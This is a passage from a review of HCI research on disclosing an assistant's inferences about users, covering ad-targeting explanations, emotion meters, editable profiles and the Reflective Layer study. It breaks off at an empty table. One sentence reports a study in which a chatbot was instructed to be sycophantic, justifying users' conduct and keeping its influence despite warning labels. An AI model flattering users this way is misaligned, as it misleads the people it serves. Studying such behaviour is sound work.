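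Kizilcec randomly varied how much students learned about how their grade was calculated. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read that an algorithm had adjusted the grade for bias and accuracy. A third group read the same explanation and saw each individual grade and how the algorithm had changed it. Everyone then answered four questions about the system, and he averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points higher than the system did.

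| What students saw | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and a description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the description and the individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The description closed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but adding the individual grades reopened it. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide some transparency, but not too much. He suggests that the numbers either confused people or drew their attention back to an outcome they thought unfair.

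The evidence for this pattern is limited. Only 30 to 39 students saw each version, and only some of them were disappointed. One of the four questions in the "trust" score was about how well students understood the grading, so the score partly measured comprehension. Disappointed students trusted the system about as much with full disclosure as with no explanation, so it is more accurate to say that full disclosure cancelled the benefit of an explanation than that it did harm.

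The higher trust also may not have been the better outcome. The description mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which reassured students but gave most of them nothing they could check. Students who saw the individual grades could tell whether one classmate had marked them far below the rest, and if that made them trust the system less, they may have been right to do so.

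A user who feels fine but is told by an assistant that she is exhausted is in a similar position to a disappointed student. "We use a well-tested method to estimate tiredness" might calm her down. "You sent messages after 1 a.m. on three nights" might irritate her, but it would let her discover that the assistant had the wrong time zone. A designer who tested both messages by asking users how much they trusted the assistant could easily choose the first, which is less useful.

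### Profiles that users can edit

None of these explanations gave people a profile they could edit. Gumbo, the assistant built on a general user model, offered one in its 2025 trial, but the trial's five participants were too few to show whether editing the profile improved the suggestions.

Bilgic and Mooney's method would suit a test of editable profiles. One group could edit the profile, a second could only read it, and a third would not see it. Each person would rate the assistant's suggestions before and after following them. If editing helped, the first group should receive better suggestions. Comparing the first group with the second would separate the benefit of correcting the profile from the benefit of understanding it. The experimenter would also have to check the edits, because some users might replace a true but unflattering sentence with a false one.

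### Advertisements based on inferences

In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) tested how people respond when they learn that a company has inferred something about them. They began with the example of a woman who may tell a friend that she is trying to lose weight, yet resent a friend who guesses it aloud, even correctly. They predicted that people would hold companies to the same standard, an idea they took partly from Nissenbaum's work on contextual integrity.

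First, 149 people rated whether Facebook should use each of 30 practices to choose advertisements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (completely agree). On average, they preferred that Facebook use information from its own site (4.58) rather than other websites (3.05), and facts they had stated (4.08) rather than facts it had inferred (3.11). The inferred facts included age, relationship status and sexual orientation. The list included no moods or other states of mind, so the gap between stated and inferred facts could be larger for the inferences that assistants make.

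In the main test of inference, 348 people filled in a short profile with details such as age and education. They also read that marketers can use what people state about themselves or infer other things from their clicks and internet connection. After an unrelated task, they saw an advertisement for an online art gallery. Some saw no explanation, while others saw a message beside the advertisement attributing it to information either "that you stated about you" or "that we inferred about you". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their interest in visiting the gallery's website and buying from it.

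| Message beside the advertisement | Average interest |
|---|---|
| None | 2.96 |
| Based on stated information | 3.10 |
| Based on inferred information | 2.52 |

Revealing the inference lowered interest by 0.44 points compared with no message, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. The difference between no message and the message about stated information could easily have been due to chance. In a similar experiment with 449 people, telling participants that an advertisement was based on their browsing of another website lowered interest by 1.04 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The two experiments used different products and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people mind where the information came from at least as much as they mind the inference. If an assistant reads users' messages to decide what to do about their calendar,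 they may object both to its use of the messages and to its inferences.

Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to privacy. They asked participants whether privacy or personalisation mattered more to them when they evaluated the advertisement, and people who had read about an inference leaned further towards privacy. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the differences between the three groups on that question narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper also reports identical statistics, including the confidence interval, for the role of privacy in two separate studies, which looks like a copying mistake.

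### What the message left out

Some participants read that the advertisement used information "we inferred about you", but everyone saw the same advertisement and the company had inferred nothing. Of the five things an assistant could disclose, the message disclosed only that the company makes inferences. It left out the conclusion, the evidence and any way to object. This may be the least appealing kind of disclosure, because it makes readers suspicious and leaves them to imagine what was inferred. Stating the inference might have reassured people ("you seem to like landscapes") or bothered them much more ("you seem lonely"). Experiments with emotion meters, which tell people what they supposedly feel, are closer to the second case.

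In the browsing experiment, participants clicked on films that interested them and then saw an advertisement for a bookshop. One group read that the advertisement was based on "the products you clicked on while browsing our website". This did not significantly lower their interest, which averaged 3.56 against 3.87 without a message. A company that picks an advertisement from someone's clicks has inferred her tastes, so it could truthfully say that the advertisement is based on either her clicks or its inferences about her. People seem to object less when a company mentions what it observed but not what it concluded. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to disclose only the evidence, which tells users the least about how the companies see them.

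People also find it hard to tell which kind of disclosure they have received. In another study, Kim and colleagues asked Facebook users to open the explanation attached to the first advertisement in their own feed and classify it. Of the 414 people who managed this, 25% said it revealed an inference, and 23% weren't sure. Audits examine whether such explanations are complete.

### Trust in the site

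The same Facebook users rated how much they trusted the company. Those whose explanations revealed more acceptable practices were more interested in the advertised product, but only if their trust was above about 3.6 on a seven-point scale. These were real advertisements, so the explanations were not assigned at random. The difference in interest may arise because advertisers who rely on information people have stated sell different products from those who rely on guesses.

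Two field experiments in 2017 avoided this problem. Kim and colleagues worked with a company that runs websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. For two weeks, some visitors saw a list of products headed "Recommended", while others saw the same kind of list with a reason in the heading.

| Heading with a reason | Visitors in the experiment | Clicking without a reason | Clicking with a reason |
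|---|---|---|---|
| "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" | 9,079 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" | 1,862 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

In both experiments, visitors who saw a reason also spent about two seconds longer on the recommended products' pages. They spent more money on those products only in the first experiment.

Both headings described practices that people already accept, so these results don show whether transparency about other practices would help, even on a trusted site. Neither experiment tested a heading that disclosed an inference. Kim and colleagues predicted that revealing an unacceptable practice would backfire even on a trusted site, by betraying that trust. They also note that they did not vary trust in the field experiments, so something else about loyalty programmes could explain the gains.

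A company that followed this research closely would announce that it uses what customers tell it and keep quiet about what it infers.

Leaving out an explanation can also put people off. *Why am I seeing this?* (Verenkotte and Spann, 2023) reports an online experiment with 400 people. Participants who found an advertisement more personalised thought it more relevant, which made them keener to click, but also more intrusive, which made them less keen. Intrusiveness put them off more when the advertiser did not explain what information it had used. The two sets of findings are compatible. An advertisement for an art gallery reveals little about what the company has inferred, so a message about inference introduces a worry that the reader might not have had. If an advertisement is conspicuously personal, she is already wondering how the company knew, and without an explanation she has to guess.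 An assistant's decision to mute a user's phone or reschedule a meeting is also conspicuously personal.

### From sellers to assistants

The advertising experiments can show that people react differently to facts they have stated and facts inferred about them, even when both lead to the same offer. They are less informative about how users would react to an assistant, because an advertisement serves the seller, so people have reason to be wary when they learn that a shop has guessed their tastes. A user has asked her assistant for help and wants it to understand her, so she may forgive guesses that she would resent from a shop. Or she may feel more exposed, because the assistant knows far more about her than a shop does.

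Purchase interest is also a poor measure of whether disclosure benefits the person who receives it. Someone who learns that an advertisement is based on a guess about her and decides not to buy may be better off, although the seller would count this as a failure. Similarly, users who saw an assistant's reasons might accept fewer of its suggestions because they had noticed which ones were mistaken. An experiment on assistants would need to test whether the suggestions users rejected were the mistaken ones.

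Most participants saw a single message for a few moments. An assistant might disclose several inferences a day for years, and users could get used to these disclosures or come to dread them. Kim and colleagues expect attitudes to change as practices become familiar. They collected their data in 2016 and 2017, before people could hold long conversations with software about their problems.

### Explaining a voice assistant

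Seymour and Such (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, surveyed people in the United Kingdom who had a voice assistant at home, and analysed 1,290 of the 1,314 responses. Each person read about a fictional assistant used by someone called Morgan. In some versions the assistant worked entirely offline, in others it used its maker's online services, and in others it also used services from outside companies. Every version described how the assistant carried out a command. Most also included information about trust, privacy or security, and the study tested every combination of the three.

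The "trust" passages described ways the assistant could fail, such as mishearing Morgan and recording a conversation by accident. The privacy passages described what happened to the recordings. Participants then rated their concerns on seven-point scales.

In addition to the basic description, some people read only the trust passage and others read only the privacy passage. Those who read the trust passage were more worried about the assistant's competence, by 0.81 points, and thought a privacy breach more likely, by 0.66 points. Seymour and Such conclude that trust explanations increase concerns about trust, while privacy explanations relieve concerns about privacy.

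Only part of this is convincing. A list of an assistant's mistakes can be expected to make people doubt it, perhaps rightly. People who read the privacy passage were significantly less worried than those who read about trust or security, but not significantly less worried than those who read only the basic description. So the privacy passage may not have reassured anyone, and the other passages may have been more alarming. Still, reading that the maker stores recordings and uses them for personalisation did not make people measurably more worried.

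The explanations hardly affected whether people thought the manufacturer was honest and well-meaning. The brand of assistant they already owned mattered more. This fits the finding that only Facebook users who trusted the company responded to acceptable explanations. Good explanations may do little to win over people who distrust an assistant's maker.

None of the passages disclosed an inference about the reader, or even about Morgan's state of mind. But the survey did test how much of an explanation people take in. Seymour and Such asked participants to explain the assistant in their own words, as if to a friend, and let them reread the text. In a sample of 400 answers, most people could explain that a spoken phrase wakes the device, and many mentioned that it might mishear. About a sixth of participants had also read that a malicious app can copy another app's name to intercept requests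 and steal personal information, but none of the answers mentioned this. Seymour and Such suspect that people leave out ideas that are new to them. That would be a serious problem for disclosing inferences, because the inferences a user most needs to hear about are often ones she didn't expect.

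## Experiments in which people are told what they feel

If an assistant tells a woman who isn't tired that she is exhausted, the message might make her feel tired or persuade her that she was tired already. Either way, she would then agree with an inference that was wrong when the assistant made it. Much of the research on this comes from one group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which built systems that told people about their own stress, mood or personality.

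### One signal, two names

*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues, 2018) began with a survey of 188 people about automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Interest was strong, and many respondents expected such a system to measure their feelings objectively. The lead researcher's dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (Hollis, 2018), gives their reasons. People who wanted to track calories or their use of time mostly hoped to improve, but 63.3% of those who wanted to track emotions and 42.4% of those who wanted to track stress mainly hoped to understand themselves or see how their emotions related to other things. One respondent wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions", and someone who wants a device for that reason is poorly placed to reject what it tells them.

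In the experiment that followed, a sensor measured the skin conductance of 64 participants. Skin conductance rises as the skin becomes moister and is a sign of bodily arousal. Hollis describes the equipment as a small device held between thumb and forefinger, with a smartwatch that vibrated when the reading rose. The researchers told one group that the system detected when they were "alert and engaged" and another that it detected when they were "stressed". They gave a third group no interpretation.

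These descriptions significantly changed how participants judged their own emotions. Many described how they had tested the system, yet still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their feelings.

Skin conductance cannot distinguish excitement from dread, so neither label was plainly false. Participants felt something while the watch buzzed and used the label to name it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a label can determine how people interpret an ambiguous feeling, but weaker evidence that it can change how they interpret a clear one. Exhaustion is often ambiguous too. A woman who feels slow one morning could attribute it to tiredness or boredom, and if an assistant suggests tiredness, she may accept that explanation.

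Psychologists have long suspected that people use their situation to interpret their own arousal. In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline and reported that those who didn't know its effects tended to pick up the mood of an actor in the same room. An attempt to repeat this in 1978 found the effect for anger and happiness but not for anxiety, and another in 1979 found little effect.

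### Changing the feeling itself

Participants in the skin-conductance experiment reported their own emotions, so the results can't show whether their feelings changed or only their opinions about those feelings. Physical measurements help distinguish the two. Wang, Zhang and Macdonald used vibration and sound to give people the impression of a fast heartbeat, and found that this could raise both their anxiety and their actual heart rate. However, a pulsing rhythm is much harder to ignore than a line of text. An earlier study that Hollis describes is closer to a disclosure. In that study, people who saw a display of their stress reported more stress than people who saw no display.

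Hollis then tested whether the stated purpose of a stress tracker mattered. Participants wore the sensor and watch during a timed test of 20 maths problems. Some read that the system would help them reduce stress, and others that it was "okay to feel stressed" and that the aim was to learn about themselves. Well-being did not differ significantly between the two groups, or between people given similar descriptions of a mood-tracking app that they used for 21 days. The earlier result came from changing the name of the state, whereas everyone in the maths experiment knew that the watch signalled stress, so the two results do not conflict.

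Hollis and colleagues suggest that designers could exploit such framing. An example would presumably be telling a nervous speaker that she is alert, which might well help her. But if the designer chose the word for its effect and did not tell her so, the message would be manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, and would not faithfully disclose what the system had inferred.

### Deferring to a random meter

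The Santa Cruz group also tested how people respond to a reading that contains no information. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018) asked 12 people to write about three events that had recently affected them. A dial called the E-meter moved as they typed, and they read that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, the dial moved at random with each word of more than four letters and drifted slowly towards one end.

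The median participant called the dial "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate. Several made excuses for its mistakes ("I did not give it enough to work with"). One thought the text alone should have scored close to neutral but added that the week had been hard, as though the dial had detected a mood that the words didn't show.

Twelve people is a very small sample, and "slightly accurate" is a weak endorsement. A dial that always drifts one way will also be right about some people by chance. More worryingly, participants tested the meter and came away satisfied. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the dial rise both times, and concluded that the meter recognised pleasant words.

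People can also defer to descriptions of their character. *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues, 2015) studied how people reacted to a system that inferred their personality and values from their social media posts. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, the researchers recruited 18 volunteers from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area, showed them their profiles and interviewed them. Springer and colleagues recount that these users quickly deferred to their profiles. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am." Users could correct their profiles but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with them or found them unflattering.

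Not everyone defers to software about what they feel. Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed social media users about software that infers emotions. Some assumed that it must be accurate because it was AI, while others doubted that any technology could detect a person's inner feelings and wanted to be able to contest its inferences. In *Speejis* (2025), a study of voice messages that software labelled with emojis for the speaker's emotion, one participant could see why the software had labelled a message as sad but insisted "that is not my feeling". That speaker had just recorded the message and knew what they had meant by it. People who defer may be those who have no firm view of their own about what they feel.

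### Seeing the workings

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, replaced the random E-meter with one that estimated people's moods from what they wrote. They trained it on 6,249 short entries whose writers had rated their own moods. It gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and combined the weights of those that appeared in a text. Its predictions explained about a quarter of the variation in people's moods and were off by an average of 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

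In the main experiment, 41 people wrote about an emotional experience. Some saw only the dial. Others also saw each word that counted, coloured from green for positive to red for negative. Afterwards, everyone rated how positive or negative their writing was and how positive or negative the meter had judged it to be. The gap between the two answers is the person's "expectation violation":

*V* = |own rating − rating attributed to the meter|

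Someone who considered her text strongly negative (1) and thought the meter had called it slightly negative (3) would have a *V* of 2. Among people who saw only the dial, *V* correlated strongly with how accurate they thought the meter was (−0.90). Among those who saw the coloured words, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (−0.18). The statistical model that Springer and Whittaker fitted to the answers implies roughly the following accuracy ratings, on a seven-point scale.

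| Expectation violation | Dial only | Dial and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Seeing how the system worked helped people who felt misread, because it explained the mistake. In a smaller study with 12 students, one wrote about a best friend's arrest, and the meter rated her text too positively. She didn't understand what the meter was responding to until she saw the colours and realised that it scored each word separately and had rated "my best friend" as positive. Kizilcec's disappointed students also trusted their grading system more after a short explanation.

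People who agreed with the dial had the opposite reaction. They had assumed it understood their story, and the colours showed them that it didn't. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter rated "thrilled" as very positive.

This loss of confidence looks more like a benefit of transparency than a drawback, as Springer and Whittaker regard it. The meter was mediocre, and people who saw how it worked gave it middling marks whether or not its reading matched their own. People who saw only the dial gave it either full marks or almost none, depending on a single reading.

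*V* is also a flawed measure because participants rated their own writing after seeing the meter's rating of it. Anyone who deferred to the meter would have moved their own rating closer to the meter's, and this would have been counted as evidence that the meter was accurate.

### Revealing detail in stages

In another experiment, reported in *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people use both versions of the meter. Beforehand, participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they were evenly split between that version and the plain dial. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, though their questionnaire answers showed no difference in workload. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the dial did so because they thought it considered the whole text and not just single words, but both versions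 ran the same program.

Detail could also mislead. People use the word "I" more when they are depressed or in a low mood, so it was reasonable for the meter to give the word a slightly negative weight, but several students in the interviews took this for an error.

Springer and Whittaker therefore propose revealing detail in stages, as the user asks for it. The meter would at first show only the overall rating and a button for asking how the meter had calculated it. The first press would show a one-sentence explanation. Further presses would show the few words that mattered most, then the remaining words, and eventually how the designers had collected the data and built the model. The idea came partly from a student who had already seen every coloured word, tried to press the button again, and said, "I want bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does."

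The woman with the muted phone might first see "Notifications are off until noon because you may be tired". If she asked why, the assistant would show her the three messages sent after 1 a.m. If she asked again, it would tell her it had assumed she was at home. The lock screen message would stay short, and she could still find the mistake about Tokyo.

Springer and Whittaker did not test the staged design, and their own results expose a weakness in it. People look into how the system works when its reading surprises them. Someone who defers to the system is not surprised, so she has no reason to press the button, even though she is the person who most needs to see the evidence. Springer and Whittaker argue that simple early feedback could usefully hide errors while people form a rough idea of the system, but they also accept that designers need to correct users' false assumptions. If the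 inference is about the user's state of mind, the opening screen should probably show at least one piece of evidence.

### What agreement is worth

The argument from correction depends on users objecting when an assistant is wrong about them. Suppose an assistant makes 100 inferences about how its users feel, and 70 are right. If users are forthright, they might accept 63 of the right ones and only 3 of the 30 wrong ones. An accepted inference then has a 95% chance of being right (63 of 66). If users instead defer to the assistant and accept 18 of the wrong ones, that chance falls to 78% (63 of 81), only slightly above the original 70%.

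Objections are still informative when users are deferential. These users reject 7 right inferences and 12 wrong ones, so a rejected inference has only a 37% chance of being right. An assistant should therefore lower its confidence sharply when a user objects and raise it only a little when she agrees. Silence should count for even less than agreement. The experts who stood in for Lumière mistakenly treated compliance as confirmation.

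The same caution applies to published accuracy figures. Participants judged the general user model's propositions after reading them. This hardly matters for a proposition about a wedding in Chicago, but a person who reads that she may be stressed by unread emails could come to agree because she has read it.

### Wording, uncertainty and asking first

Tentative wording is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examined how people reacted when an AI rewrote their accounts of their troubles more positively, in the first person. One participant objected that it was "speaking as me", and another compared it to a person who presumes to understand someone completely. Many others read the text as outside advice and didn't mind. An assistant should therefore speak as an outsider, saying "you may be tired" rather than "I'm exhausted today". This addresses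 resentment but not deference, since the people who resent a description are not the ones who defer to it.

A disclaimer may do little to reduce an assistant's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to treat the user's conduct in a personal matter as justified. Labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. If "this is only an estimate" works the same way, it will make an assistant seem modest but leave its users just as persuaded.

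Displaying a system's confidence has had inconsistent effects. It made no difference to trust or acceptance in the Rijksmuseum art recommender. Springer and Whittaker cite one study in which it improved people's opinion of a system, and another in which explanations led people to question a system even when it was right. The relevant outcome here is whether people correct false inferences, not their opinion of the system. A useful test would plant some false inferences, show half the participants "exhausted (70%)" and the other half "exhausted", and count how many of the false ones each group corrected.

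The case for asking before telling is clearer, because the assistant gets the user's view before it can influence that view. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, used this order with 20 people from one organisation. A language model read their workplace communications, such as meeting transcripts and group chats, and rated how well statements like "I always have a lot to say" described them. Participants first rated themselves on the same statements, then saw both sets of ratings side by side, with large disagreements in red and excerpts from their own conversations as evidence.

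The excerpts helped participants spot places where the model had mischaracterised them, and also led some to revise their ratings of themselves. The revisions were visible because participants had rated themselves beforehand, but it is harder to tell whether those people had learned something or merely deferred to the model. The model also tended to rate people too highly on desirable traits, and few users will correct an error that flatters them. A transcript also contains plenty of evidence of how someone speaks but may contain almost none of their mood.

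*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) found a similar limit when it compared young people's private messages with their questionnaire answers. The messages were better evidence of what had happened in a conversation than of experiences that depended on a judgement nobody had written down. The paper recommends that systems separate what they observed from what they infer, and defer to the person about how an experience felt, while recognising that people's own accounts can be wrong.

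An assistant following this advice would ask "How rested do you feel?" before mentioning exhaustion, because "Are you exhausted?" suggests an answer. Even a neutral question interrupts the user, and frequent questions about mood may do harm. Hollis cites a study in which people with depression who recorded their mood by text message every day reported a decline relative to a comparison group. The question is hardly worth asking before muting a phone. It makes more sense before the assistant stores "often exhausted" in the user's profile, because that label could shape months of suggestions, and her later agreement with it would be weak evidence that it was accurate.

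## Surveys, and studies that show people inferences drawn from their own data

An assistant that asks a user how rested she feels before telling her that she seems exhausted still assumes that she wants to discuss it. What people say they want depends heavily on how researchers ask. Many people object to software that infers emotions in general, but when they see a list of conclusions about themselves, they are mostly curious and object only to some of them.

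### When people want an explanation

The most detailed evidence on when people want to know why a system singled them out comes from advertising. For *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, Lee, Logas and colleagues followed 60 people through four weeks of ordinary web browsing. Up to six times a day, a browser extension showed them an ad they had seen in the past two hours and asked whether they wanted to know more about why it was targeted at them. They said yes for 1,281 of 4,251 ads (30%), though the rate varied widely between people. The share would probably be lower without the extension, because it drew attention to each ad and presented all of them as targeted, though some were not.

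People mainly wanted an explanation when an advertisement surprised them. Participants rated how unexpected and how creepy each advertisement was on five-point scales. Each extra point for unexpectedness multiplied the odds that they wanted an explanation by about 3.3, and each extra point for creepiness by about 1.6. Personality and general attitudes to privacy added little to predictions of whether they wanted one.

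Lee and colleagues report that people who worried more about privacy wanted fewer explanations, at least before the analysis accounted for their reactions to each advertisement. That finding may reflect a scoring error. Participants averaged 16.6 on a scale of privacy concern that should run from 10 to 70, which would imply very little concern. If low scores meant high concern, then people who worried more wanted more explanations.

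In interviews, 36 of the participants explained their answers. Many already had a theory and wanted to check it. One man who saw an advertisement for a hair-loss treatment thought Reddit had inferred from the forums he followed that he was bald. Others wanted to know why the system had got them wrong, including one who felt insulted by an advertisement that implied they needed free groceries. People who turned down explanations often believed they already knew the reason, but some had given up. One saw no point in learning how companies collected his data when "they're gonna do it anyways".

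These results favour a "why?" button over an explanation attached to everything an assistant does. But the advertisements people didn't ask about include some they understood, some they wrongly thought they understood, and some they felt powerless to change. The woman with the muted phone might assume she had left it on silent overnight, and so never press the button.

### Emotions, diagnoses and disabilities

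People are warier of software that infers their feelings. Andalibi and Buss, in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, cite a British survey by McStay in which 50.6% of respondents were uncomfortable with emotion recognition. Another 30.6% were comfortable if the results were anonymous, and only 8.2% were comfortable even if the results could be linked to them. An assistant can't offer anonymity, because it infers a user's feelings in order to help that user. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that only about one person in twelve would accept an assistant doing this. However, the survey asked about settings such as social media, where the company has more to gain from the inference than the user does.

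Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 American social media users at length. Many found emotion recognition invasive or frightening, and one compared data about emotions to a therapist's notes. For some, the reaction depended on what a company would do with the results, while others objected to any use. Participants expected to post less, write more vaguely or leave the platform. Thirteen people's predictions of their own behaviour are weak evidence, but they were not unusually private, since the researchers had chosen people who posted about both good and bad experiences.

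People who might benefit from such inferences take a different view. For *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) held online workshops with 32 young people about Mia, a chatbot originally designed for professionals in Australian youth mental health services. Participants who tried it liked seeing how it had interpreted their words and how it got from its first inferences about them to a recommended treatment. This let them decide for themselves whether it had interpreted them correctly.

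Some participants worried that a prediction that someone's mental health was likely to get worse, even if correct, could upset that person and put them off seeking help. Most still thought that hiding such information would be disempowering and unethical. One would have been annoyed to discover a separate view for clinicians, because "the point of a clinician is to be explaining stuff to you". Clinicians do explain things, but they also choose when to do so and stay to answer questions. People who volunteer to help design a chatbot may be more eager to see its conclusions than the average patient.

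For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT. Half of them first described giving the assistant instructions rather than naming a diagnosis. For example, one asks for wheelchair-accessible outings but has never told ChatGPT which condition they have. Two thought an assistant had inferred their disability from other things they had written or uploaded.

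The paper recommends that an assistant that infers a user's disability should show them the inference and let them confirm, correct or discard it. The interviews give this some support. Five participants discussed having a visible record of what an assistant stores and where the information in its answers comes from. All five liked the idea, though the interviewer had suggested most of the designs. One wanted the assistant to introduce old information with words like "Based on what you said". But another participant, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, uses ChatGPT without an account so that it can never produce "an evaluation of who I am", and would see a profile page as a list of such evaluations.

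None of the 12 suggested that an assistant should ask about disability. One disliked the idea of profiling questions, though another would have answered if asked. Taheri and colleagues conclude that assistants should not ask, which conflicts with the case for asking users about their state before telling them what the assistant has inferred. Asking about a need would ease the conflict. For example, an assistant could ask "Should I stick to places without steps?", which would help someone who uses a wheelchair without requiring them to say so. However, if the assistant has already stored "uses a wheelchair", the user would not learn that from the question, so the inference should still appear in a profile that the user can open.

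### Inferences from people's ChatGPT histories

None of these studies showed people a list of inferences drawn from their own histories. To find out how people react to such a list, Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer, a web application that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and displays them. They adapted the design of the general user model to show inferences to people instead of supplying them to an assistant.

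It works in five steps:

1. The user uploads an export of their ChatGPT history. The software takes up to 100 recent conversations, and up to four of the user's messages from the beginning and end of each.
2. A small language model extracts observations, each with a link to the message it came from. The software then looks for related observations in other conversations.
3. A stronger model draws inferences from these observations and gives each a confidence score. It sorts them into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals.
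4. The same model estimates how sensitive each inference is. Following contextual integrity, it considers the type of information, the setting, whether the user would expect the inference, and what harm could follow if it got out.
5. The model revises its inferences in the light of one another, as a general user model does.

For instance, the system might observe that someone is a software engineer at Google and infer that they earn between $180,000 and $250,000. The average participant's history contained 208 messages, which yielded 554 observations and 411 inferences. That is about two inferences per message, and more in total than most people would want to review.

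The 18 participants were regular ChatGPT users in the United States. They spent 15 to 20 minutes exploring the inferences about them, then each chose one inference that stood out to them from every category. The system added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. Each participant had 12 inferences, except one who had 11, for a total of 215. Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 on six statements, including "This inference is accurate about me/my life". The researchers did not see the inferences unless a participant chose to share them.

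Average comfort was 3.97 out of 5. On a questionnaire about their feelings afterwards, participants scored 4.33 for "interested" but 1.67 for "upset" and 1.72 for "afraid". One participant compared the experience to reading a journal, because it revealed patterns he would not have noticed in the chats themselves. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman found a statement about her perseverance under strain, based on conversations about caregiving and a heavy course load. It brought back memories of that period, and she was startled by how much she had told OpenAI.

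Her reaction shows why an average can mislead. If an assistant shows a user twelve inferences and she finds eleven interesting, she may still remember only the twelfth.

### Measuring creepiness

Researchers have measured creepiness in different ways. Lee and colleagues asked people whether they found an advertisement creepy, which leaves each person to decide what the word means. Monteiro and colleagues combined ratings of intrusiveness ("This inference feels like a violation of my personal boundaries") and surprise ("I did not expect the system to make this inference about me"). They used the term "creepy corner" for inferences that scored high on both ratings.

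| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

People are uncomfortable with inferences that violate their boundaries, which is to be expected because the questions about comfort and boundaries are nearly the same. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative. Among intrusive inferences, the surprising ones scored 1.43 points lower for comfort. This difference is based on 35 inferences from 18 people, so its exact size is uncertain. Surprise and intrusiveness also each predicted discomfort separately in a statistical model that allowed for repeated ratings by the same person.

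Surprise also changed what people objected to. When an inference was intrusive but expected, they objected to what the system had inferred. When it was also unexpected, they asked how the system could have inferred it, a concern that 15 of the 18 people raised. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't expected anyone to be able to work that out from her chats, though she didn't dispute the inference or regret anything she had written.

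The first time an assistant shows a user an unexpected inference, the disclosure may make her uneasy. Withholding it only postpones the unease, because she will be at least as surprised if she discovers the inference by accident. A general notice that the assistant estimates health and mood would make later inferences less surprising, and showing the evidence would explain how the assistant reached them. Monteiro and colleagues found that participants used the evidence to decide what to correct or restrict. However, everyone in the study could see the evidence, so we can't tell how much more uncomfortable people would have been without it.

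### Right but unwelcome, or simply wrong

Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences (77%) as accurate, but they rated 23 of those as not valuable for the system to know. Two-thirds of participants described inferences that went beyond what they used ChatGPT for. One used it mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Half questioned whether an inference would help the system do anything. One woman agreed that the system had described her planning habits correctly but couldn't see why it would need that information.

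A smaller group of 15 inferences were accurate and made people uncomfortable. They tended to involve emotional subjects, details of identity that could expose someone to discrimination, or confidential work. One participant found an inference about legal records and gender identity "a little bit of a violation" given the political climate. Another did not want anyone to learn what was new about their unpublished research.

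Inaccurate inferences caused discomfort much more often than accurate ones. Participants were uncomfortable with 9% of the inferences they rated accurate (15 of 166) and with 22 of those they rated inaccurate, or about two-thirds. In one case, someone had pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the system treated a detail in it as a fact about them. In another, the system treated a woman's single request as a habit. She wanted to be able to reply that this was wrong and that she had only asked once.

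These mistakes all happen because the system treats pasted documents, brainstorming for courses and questions asked for other people as information about the user. Taheri and colleagues heard similar complaints. One of their participants researches organisations for clients, and an assistant concluded that the participant worked for those organisations.

Participants wanted different remedies for the two kinds of discomfort. They wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, but some would let the system keep a true and private one if they could control who used it. A profile page with only a "delete" button therefore gives them too little choice. Some also wanted inferences to expire once a task was finished. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject each new inference before the system relies on it. But the system drew 411 inferences about the average participant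 from a fraction of their history, so most people would soon stop reading them.

### Who receives the inference

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference: the AI platform improving future conversations, advertisers showing relevant advertisements, and other companies' tools personalising actions taken on the user's behalf, such as scheduling an appointment. The table gives average comfort out of 5 for all inferences, and for the categories that people guarded most and least.

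| Recipient and use | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
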